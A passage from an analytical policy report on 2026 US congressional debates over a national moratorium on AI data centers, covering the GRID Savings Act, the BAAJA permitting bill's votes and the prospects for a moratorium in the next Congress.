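By then he had softened. On 20 July he told his committee that "we may need a moratorium" if Congress failed to set sufficient limits, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Full Committee Markup* (2026). In an interview published on 29 July in Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026), he said that as chair he would first pursue "federal guardrails", including pollution rules, standards for where data centers can go and protection for ratepayers. He would keep a moratorium as a threat in case Congress couldn't agree on them. New York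 had instead paused permits while it worked on rules, but Pallone said, "We're kind of both saying the same thing."

The Moratorium Act would stop work on a half-built data center while Congress wrote the rules, but Pallone's July plan would let work continue. His threat of a national halt is also weaker than it sounds, because a halt would need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, just as the rules would. A Congress that couldn't agree on pollution standards probably wouldn't agree on a ban.

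As chair, Pallone would have more direct power over companies because he could call executives to testify and demand documents. Over four months, his staff had met with Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to ask about their energy use, environmental effects and dealings with communities. He said most of them were providing useful information but SpaceXAI was not. On 28 July he wrote to Musk to request emissions, power and water records and visits to SpaceXAI's two Colossus data centers in the Memphis area. The company had run gas turbines there before seeking air pollution permits. Pallone denied having a political motive.

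Pallone's reasons for wanting a halt came largely from his central New Jersey district. About half a dozen towns there had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected large projects, he told Siegel, and most states had no rules of their own. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency was loosening federal rules. It had proposed letting data centers start construction before they had permits, and in late July it declared that generators that don't sell power to the grid are exempt from its acid rain standards. Data centers that run on their own gas turbines would benefit from that exemption, so Pallone's pollution rules would matter most for companies that avoid the grid.

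In September, Pallone was still accusing Trump and Republican leaders of ridiculing or ignoring people's concerns, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Republicans for Weak Response to Data Centers Crisis* (2026). It is unclear whether he has raised the idea of a moratorium again since the election.

### Democrats who want rules without a halt

Kathy Castor, a senior Democrat on Pallone's committee who wrote the Ratepayer Protection Act with a Republican, openly disagreed with him. She told Siegel she understood Pallone's position, since local governments in New Jersey kept sending him resolutions against AI data centers. "But I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now,'" she said.

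In August, Sen. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, opposed a moratorium on data centers "because it will simply push them to the places with the lowest standards", Siegel (2026) reported in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. Heinrich said companies would build somewhere anyway, probably in the communities least able to resist.

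Heinrich's argument, like the industry's warning about New York, is a better objection to a pause in one state than to a national one. It also supports national minimum standards, which Pallone wants too, so the two likely chairs may be closer on the rules than on what to do if Congress can't pass them.

Sen. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania rejected the idea more bluntly. Soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their bill in the spring, he argued that a moratorium would be "China First", according to the Washington Examiner. Trump has made the same argument.

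Other Democrats assumed that construction would continue. Rep. Paul Tonko of New York and Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland sponsored the Power for the People Act, another bill to protect consumers from rising energy prices. Tonko's fact sheet on the bill, *Protecting Consumers from Rising Energy Prices*, describes data centers as critical to national security and a source of good jobs. The sponsors could still support a temporary halt, but an argument for one would probably not begin with those points.

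### Party leaders, moderates and governors

Neither of the Democrats' leaders in Congress had endorsed a moratorium by the summer. Chuck Schumer came closer to rejecting one. On 14 July he told union leaders at the Capitol that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to cover their own costs and benefit the places around them, but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" The construction unions were campaigning against bans, so he had good reason to reassure his audience. But he was describing his caucus's position, and his later vote for BAAJA was consistent with that position.

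Hakeem Jeffries was more noncommittal. He said in June that he hadn't discussed the moratorium with Pallone and that it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment". He may have been waiting to see how voters responded to the issue in the election, or he may have wanted to avoid contradicting a senior colleague.

Both men made their statements months before the November call, and it is unclear whether either has answered it. It is also unclear whether the New Democrat Coalition, the main group of moderate House Democrats, has responded or where it stands on a national halt.

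In New Jersey, Gov. Mikie Sherrill announced "guardrails" on data centers to control costs, according to Siegel. Sherrill was a moderate in the House, and Pallone pointed to her plan as an example of state action. The plan is her standing position, not a reply to McGovern. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but it is unclear what its governor, Abigail Spanberger, proposes as an alternative to a halt.

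Democratic governors elsewhere had taken different approaches. New York's governor paused permits, Illinois's proposed pausing only tax incentives, and Maine's vetoed a temporary ban.

### The GRID Savings Act

Heinrich's alternative to a moratorium is the GRID Savings Act, which he released on 3 August. GRID stands for Guarding Ratepayers from Increased Demand-costs, according to the National Association of Counties. Heinrich said the bill would give "teeth" to the promises companies made in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

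The bill is modeled on the rules for connecting power plants to the grid. A company that wants to connect a new plant must go through a detailed review of the plant's effects on the network, then pay for the upgrades needed to connect safely and put up money to show that it intends to finish the project. Large electricity users have not had to follow the same federal rules. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's summary, *GRID Savings Act*, says the bill would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to write similar rules for customers that need 150 megawatts or more.

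Requiring a large deposit for each request could also reduce speculation, because fewer developers would file the same project in five places.

The bill would apply to any customer of that size, so a big aluminum smelter would have to pay too. In practice, the threshold excludes many large users other than data centers, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media. It also excludes many data centers, since a 140-megawatt site would be exempt from the new rules despite being seven times the Moratorium Act's main threshold.

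Data centers covered by the bill might not pay all the costs they cause. The committee's summary refers to "certain necessary grid upgrades", and Latitude Media reports that the bill deals only with transmission. The Ratepayer Protection Act's standard would also cover power plants and local distribution equipment, but states could decline to adopt it.

Suppose a 200-megawatt data center needs $40 million of transmission upgrades, $20 million of local equipment and a $400 million share of a new power plant. (These figures are invented.) Heinrich's bill would make the company pay up to $40 million. A state that adopted the House standard would charge it the full $460 million, while a state that declined would keep its existing rules. Heinrich's bill is stricter because nobody could opt out, but the House standard would save other customers much more in states that adopted it.

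Texas would largely escape because its main grid is separate from the interstate network. The gap is substantial, since more large customers are waiting to connect to the Texas grid than to any other in the country.

States have traditionally controlled how large customers connect to the grid, so the bill would also give FERC a new role. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, sides with Heinrich on this point. He argued in October 2025 that FERC already has authority over large customers on interstate lines. In June 2026, FERC declined to take over the process and instead ordered regional grid operators, except the one in Texas, to justify their existing terms or rewrite them. Latitude Media thought this would probably be much faster than writing a new federal rule.

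By the time Heinrich released his bill, eighteen states already had a tariff designed for data centers in effect or approved, nine under Democratic governors and nine under Republicans. The median tariff applied at 50 megawatts and above, a third of Heinrich's threshold. His bill would therefore matter most for very large projects in states without such a tariff, and for transmission lines that serve several states.

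Unlike a moratorium, the GRID Savings Act would let construction continue and might speed some of it up. A company could choose to pay for major transmission lines and receive transmission service in return, which Latitude Media says could get it connected sooner. A hyperscaler might be willing to pay, since a delay of a few months can cost it more than the line.

Like a large-load tariff, the bill would do little about high capacity prices in PJM's region. Heinrich said he would also look at water use and companies' commitments to communities, but those are separate plans. The bill covers part of the Moratorium Act's demand on electricity bills, but not its demands on AI safety and jobs.

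### What BAAJA changes for data centers

Heinrich soon got a version of his payment rule through Congress. In September he had blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act because he thought it didn't go far enough, CBS News reported in *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*. On 30 September, the day a Senate vote to take up that bill failed, he introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA) with Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia.

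BAAJA is nearly 500 pages long and mostly concerns federal permits for energy, transportation and industrial projects. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). States could use the money to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report separately how much electricity they sell to data centers. The reporting rule resembles a small part of the Moratorium Act, which would require much more detailed quarterly reports on each site.

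Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The extra $3.5 billion a year is about $27 for each of the country's roughly 130 million households, and households would get less than that because businesses pay for transmission too. By comparison, PJM's market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of capacity costs to data centers in one region in one year. BAAJA's payment rule is worth having, but it addresses only part of the complaint about bills.

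The bill's sponsors hope to deal with the rest by increasing supply. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Heinrich said the bill would help the country "get to 'yes' or 'no' on energy projects faster", and Whitehouse said it would "flood the grid with clean, affordable energy". Whitehouse acknowledged that the bill was a compromise. If it leads to more power plants and transmission lines, it could lower the capacity prices that a payment rule can't affect, though probably not for several years.

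The bill also speeds up fossil fuel projects. Allie Rosenbluth of the environmental group Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry" that would bring fossil fuels onto the grid through data centers. Labor unions and the clean energy industry supported the bill, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill*. Clean energy companies had a good reason to want permits that are hard to revoke, since Heinrich accuses the Trump administration of limiting wind and solar, but such permits would not help a wind farm that cannot get one.

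Critics objected most to that durability. Symons, who was urging House Democrats to vote no, wrote that the bill would create "forever permits" and constrain future presidents. The sponsors' own summary partly supports him. It says projects will keep their permits except in extraordinary circumstances, after violations of the law or under a court order. "Forever" is therefore too strong, but a new president who simply disliked a project would struggle to cancel it.

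The conservation group More Than Just Parks says in *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)* that the bill goes further, preventing a court from stopping a project even if it finds that the approval broke the environmental review law. This seems to conflict with the sponsors' exception for court orders, but both accounts could be right if courts can still stop projects that break other laws, such as those on water pollution.

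Supporters and opponents of BAAJA agreed that the bill would help the data center industry. Sen. Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, argued for it in the Senate on 17 November, the day of the House Democrats' press conference. He said that if the bill failed, American leadership in data centers and AI would go "right out the door". There is no indication that he was responding to McGovern.

### The amendment on public lands

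The day after the press conference, Democrats Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley of Oregon came close to forcing the Senate to vote on a much smaller ban, an amendment to BAAJA that would have kept data centers off public lands. Wyden had already proposed this as a separate bill, which he announced in *Wyden Introduces Bill to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (2026) on the day Heinrich and the others introduced BAAJA.

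The senators managing the debate left the amendment off their list of possible votes. Wyden and Merkley then objected to the schedule for the other amendments, which stalled the bill on the night of 18 November, according to *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026). The article is from the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposed BAAJA. Scheduling votes this way normally requires every senator's consent, so one objection can block the schedule. But an objection can't stop a bill for long if 60 senators want to move ahead.

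Wyden blamed Republicans, who he said were "too afraid to stand up to Trump" even though Americans had voted to rein in data centers. Symons blamed all four sponsors, including Heinrich and Whitehouse, and said they had blocked every amendment, even their own update to the bill. Both men had reasons to assign blame as they did, since Heinrich and Whitehouse are Wyden's Democratic colleagues and Symons wanted other Democrats to abandon the bill.

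Symons's version is probably closer to what happened, because sponsors from both parties had reason to fear changes. Guthrie warned on 18 November that the deal would "fall apart" if Congress removed the sections Lee wanted. But Symons overstates when he claims that only the four sponsors had a say among senators. Groetzinger, who also opposed the bill, describes Armstrong as a key negotiator.

The land at stake was small by the standards of the American West. Developers had proposed at least 17 data center campuses and 13 related projects on more than 24,000 acres of public land in six western states, according to federal records Groetzinger cites. That is about 38 square miles, or around 0.01% of the land the Bureau of Land Management oversees. Symons counts 35 applications and expects many more now that the bill has passed. Even a few sites could strain water supplies in a state as dry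 as Nevada or Arizona, so the total acreage is a poor measure of local harm.

Also on 18 November, 115 conservation, community and faith groups asked the interior and agriculture secretaries for an immediate moratorium on new commercial data centers on public lands. They argued that the administration had not established whether the law allows data centers there. Their letter came a day after the House Democrats' call, but it sought a much narrower halt, which the two secretaries could impose without Congress. It is best treated as a later statement on data centers rather than a response to that call.

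### How Democrats voted

The Senate passed BAAJA 62–33 on 19 November. According to Edwards, fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Schumer, and two Republicans voted against it, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The other 31 votes against must have come from Democrats and the independents who caucus with them, so that group opposed the bill by about two to one.

The House was more closely divided than the Senate. On 1 December, members voted 213–210 to open debate. Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat in favor, and Victoria Spartz of Indiana was the only Republican against. The House then passed the bill 249–176 (Groetzinger, 2026, *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*), sending it to Trump.

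The first House vote helps to estimate how Democrats voted in the second. More Than Just Parks lists the ten members who missed the first vote, six of them Republicans. Adding those six to Spartz and the 212 Republicans who voted yes gives 219 Republicans. The bill received 249 votes, so at least 30 Democrats must have voted for it, even if every Republican did. If only a few Republicans voted no, about four in five House Democrats opposed it.

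Jeffries warned that the bill would cut the time people have to sue over a project from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). He must also have voted against opening debate, since Golden was the only Democrat in favor and Jeffries wasn't absent. But members nearly always follow their party on such procedural votes, so his warning is better evidence of his view. The Democrats' two leaders therefore appear to have disagreed about the month's most important data center legislation.

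A vote for BAAJA is fairly good evidence that a Democrat didn't want a national halt, at least at the time, because its supporters had said it would help data centers grow. A Democrat could still have supported both, believing that data centers should pay for the grid whenever companies are allowed to build them.

Votes against the bill are much weaker evidence of support for a halt. Sen. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada voted no because she thought the bill ignored tribes' views and weakened a law that protects historic places, according to Edwards. She also said the country needs permitting reform. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, urged the House to reject the bill over concerns about fossil fuels, clean water, public lands and wildlife. A Democrat could have agreed with any of these objections and still opposed the Moratorium Act, as Castor did before the vote.

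## Could the new Congress pass a moratorium?

Congress almost certainly won't enact a moratorium before 2029. Supporters are far from having the votes to pass the Moratorium Act, let alone to override the veto that Trump would very likely issue. But some supporters are about to gain real power over data centers, and they could use part of it without his signature.

### Starting again in January

The Moratorium Act expires when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any member can reintroduce it without a vote, but the new bill would start with no cosponsors, so even McGovern would have to sign on again.

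The House bill had not moved between its introduction in June and late August, according to the U.S. Congress record. It had gone to two committees, and the speaker could decide how long the second, Foreign Affairs, had to consider it. If the sponsors put the export ban in a separate bill, the rest would probably go only to Energy and Commerce, which Pallone is likely to chair.

The sponsors could also add an end date or adopt Pallone's narrower conditions. That might attract Democrats who worry about utility bills and pollution but don't want construction to wait until Congress has also dealt with job losses from AI. The sponsors have so far shown no sign of planning any of these changes.

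### What the likely chairs could do

Democrats had apparently not finished filling posts by early December. A 2 December press release from the Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee* (2026), still called Hakeem Jeffries the "speaker-designate" because the full House doesn't elect a speaker until it meets in January. The Steering and Policy Committee recommends most committee chairs to the party's House members. At about the same time, CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* (2026) described the state's Democrats as "poised" to lead committees. So Pallone, McGovern and Pingree are all in line for their posts, but there is no sign that Democrats had formally confirmed any of them.

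As chair of Energy and Commerce, Pallone could hold hearings on the Moratorium Act and schedule a committee vote on it. He couldn't make the committee approve it, and Kathy Castor, one of its senior Democrats, has already said she doesn't support a halt. Siegel pointed out in July that a committee leader may run into trouble by pursuing a contentious policy that most of the party doesn't support.

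McGovern would have a different kind of power as chair of the Rules Committee. Most major bills reach the House floor under a resolution from that committee, which sets the length of debate and which amendments members can offer. The committee can also waive the usual requirement that an amendment be on the same subject as the bill. McGovern could therefore try to give the House a vote on a moratorium as an amendment to, say, an energy bill. But the House would have to adopt the resolution first. The speaker also traditionally picks the majority's members of the committee, so its chair rarely defies the speaker, and the vote probably wouldn't happen if Jeffries didn't want it.

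McGovern's last period as chair is a useful guide. In 2019 his committee held the first congressional hearing on Medicare for All, a plan for national health insurance that more than 100 House Democrats had cosponsored. The hearing drew a lot of attention to the plan, but the House never voted on it, even though Democrats held the majority.

Pingree's likely post is narrower but may be the most practical of the three. Her subcommittee writes the yearly bill that funds the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Congress can use that bill to bar either agency from spending money on a particular task. One sentence could stop the Interior Department from approving data centers on public lands, which Wyden and Merkley tried to do through BAAJA. Another could stop the EPA from finishing its proposal to cut back public involvement in air pollution permits. Siegel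 lists that proposal among the EPA's recent moves to loosen the rules.

These conditions normally expire with the year's funding and can restrict only what federal agencies do. Most data centers are on private land and depend mainly on state and local permits, so Pingree could not stop them this way.

*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders is set to chair the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee again. He could hold hearings there on AI and jobs. But his own moratorium bill went to the Commerce Committee, and a reintroduced version would probably go there too, so he would need that committee's chair to help move it.

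### Counting the votes

Democrats had won at least 258 House seats by 22 November, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). By 5 December they had at least 260, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come. They will hold 56 Senate seats, including two independents, and Republicans will hold 44.

Known supporters are much scarcer. Of the 15 House members who had sponsored the Moratorium Act by late August, at least three (Steve Cohen, Jesús García and Bonnie Watson Coleman) did not run for reelection, which leaves at most 12. Adding Pingree, Pallone and the two members-elect who spoke at the Capitol brings the total to 16. The count is generous in including Pallone, who wanted a moratorium on different terms and has softened since. But it may leave out members who signed on after August or who would vote for the bill without sponsoring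 it.

In the Senate, Sanders was the bill's only sponsor. Josh Hawley also wants a national moratorium, which makes two.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes | Known supporters of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 260 | None | 16 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 260 | 30 | 16 |
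| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 | 2 |

(The House figures and the Senate override assume that everybody votes. If some members are absent, the numbers fall slightly.)

House Democrats could lose 42 of their own votes and still pass the bill without any Republicans, or 44 if they win both runoffs. About 84% of them would therefore have to vote for a moratorium. Roughly four in five House Democrats voted against BAAJA on 1 December. If the same share of the new caucus voted for a moratorium, the bill would get about 208 votes, ten short of a majority. This comparison overstates support for a moratorium, because many Democrats opposed BAAJA for reasons unrelated to stopping data centers.

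The new Democratic members make the outcome harder to predict. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats, many in districts that had recently elected Republicans. A new member from such a district may have campaigned against data centers but still be nervous about voting to shut down construction sites where local union members work.

Supporters could also try to bypass the party's leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a House vote if 218 members sign it. A petition only helps when leaders are blocking a bill that a majority of the House supports, and the moratorium has 16 known supporters.

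In the Senate, the bill would need four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. John Fetterman and Martin Heinrich have both opposed a moratorium, so without them it would need six. Hawley might vote for it, but it's hard to name five other Republicans who would.

Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement by changing how the Senate applies its rules, which takes only a simple majority. They could also use budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets some tax and spending bills pass without 60 votes. A ban on construction would probably not qualify, since its effect on the federal budget would be incidental to its purpose, but a tax on data centers might. The president could still veto a bill passed by either route.

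The main obstacle is therefore the need to override a veto. An override would take 11 Republican senators and at least 28 House Republicans, even if Democrats won both runoffs and voted unanimously. As of late August no Republican in either chamber had sponsored the Moratorium Act. Republicans might break with Trump on data centers if they feared the issue enough, but they could vote for much milder bills first.

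### What experts predicted

In July, Siegel judged that aggressive regulation of data centers was unlikely to become law in 2027, because Democrats looked likelier to win the House than the Senate and the Trump administration was bullish on AI. Democrats went on to win both chambers, which removes the first obstacle, but the administration is still bullish on AI.

After the election, Edwards asked several experts what Democrats might do, and their answers appeared on 12 November, before the House Democrats' call. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, thought that a proposal like the Moratorium Act was "likely to be put forward again" but that it was unclear how much support it would gain. He thought a push for more federal mandates was more likely, because Democrats had already rejected voluntary standards.

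Lauren Bridges, who studies media and technology at the University of Virginia, expected reforms on electricity costs, the environment and how officials approve projects. Her examples would all let construction continue. They include separate electricity rates for data centers, direct taxes, water impact assessments and an end to the non-disclosure agreements that keep some projects secret.

Tim Profeta of Duke University came closest to predicting a halt. He said he "would not be surprised" if new Democratic leaders paused development while they worked out how to balance the competing interests. But he expected them to look for ways to allow responsible development, as the governors of Virginia and New Jersey had. None of the three gave a probability, and Profeta's remark could refer to either a state or a national pause.

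The vote count supports Tarnowski's view. He was talking about a push for mandates, though, and the president can veto those too.

### What supporters could get without a moratorium

Hearings and investigations are the easiest to get because they don't need the Senate or the president. In *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates told its clients to expect more of both and warned that the choice of committee chairs would affect the risks to private companies. As chair, Pallone could subpoena data center companies for records of their water use, emissions and power contracts, which overlap with the quarterly reports that the Moratorium Act would require. Subpoenas would be a patchy substitute for those reports because a committee only has time to pursue some companies, and those companies can fight the subpoenas in court. The records could still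 settle some arguments about what particular sites consume.

Binding rules on costs are harder to pass but still possible. After the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act almost unanimously in September, critics of data centers wanted Congress to do more but found no obvious next step, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked that bill as too weak, and from January they can bring up a stronger one themselves.

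Trump might find such a bill awkward to veto, since it would make his own Ratepayer Protection Pledge binding. BAAJA has already dealt with some of the grid costs, so the main things left to bargain over are power plants, local equipment, water, pollution and disclosure.

Democrats could also use spending bills to restrict data centers, because the president can't veto only part of a bill. If they added a ban on new data centers on public lands to the Interior Department's funding bill, Trump would have to accept the ban or veto the whole bill and risk closing parts of the government. He might well accept a restriction that small. He would probably veto a spending bill that included the whole Moratorium Act, and many Democrats wouldn't want to close the government over a policy they don't support. Republican senators could also block either bill before it reached him.

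Such concessions would satisfy some supporters of a halt more than others. Pallone's main demands were about utility bills, air and water, and a set of strict rules could meet most of them. Sanders also wants to slow AI itself, which would not happen just because data centers paid for their own power plants. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* says the bill is meant to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

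### What supporters did next

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency", but no vote followed. The speech had no legal effect because, as Gioino explained, by law only the president can declare a national emergency.

Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humans. These were his priorities more than a data center moratorium, and they are the aims of a separate bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Rep. Greg Casar of Texas. The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September.

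Sanders cited data centers as evidence of what voters want. By Giella's count, voters had approved 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, and Sanders called this "an unmistakable message". Other counts have different totals, but they all show restrictions winning nearly everywhere. The message is less clear than he suggested, because someone who votes to keep a noisy building out of town may have no view on superintelligence, or may use AI every day and want the building somewhere else.

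The two bills would also have different effects. A pause on advanced AI would remove one reason to build the largest data centers, which companies use to train new models. It wouldn't necessarily stop companies from building data centers to run their existing models, and those also need power and water.

Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January, according to Gioino. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, says only that he will do so next year, and adds that Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Neither article gives a date for reintroducing the Moratorium Act, and Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and McGovern do not appear to have announced one by early December. They are unlikely to drop the bill after campaigning for it all year, but Sanders seems to have shifted his attention to the risks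 of AI itself.

Curi describes the speech as a playbook for the 2028 presidential race. The race is a more realistic target than a law in 2027, since a president willing to sign a moratorium could not take office before January 2029. The next Congress will also have expired by then, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill yet again.
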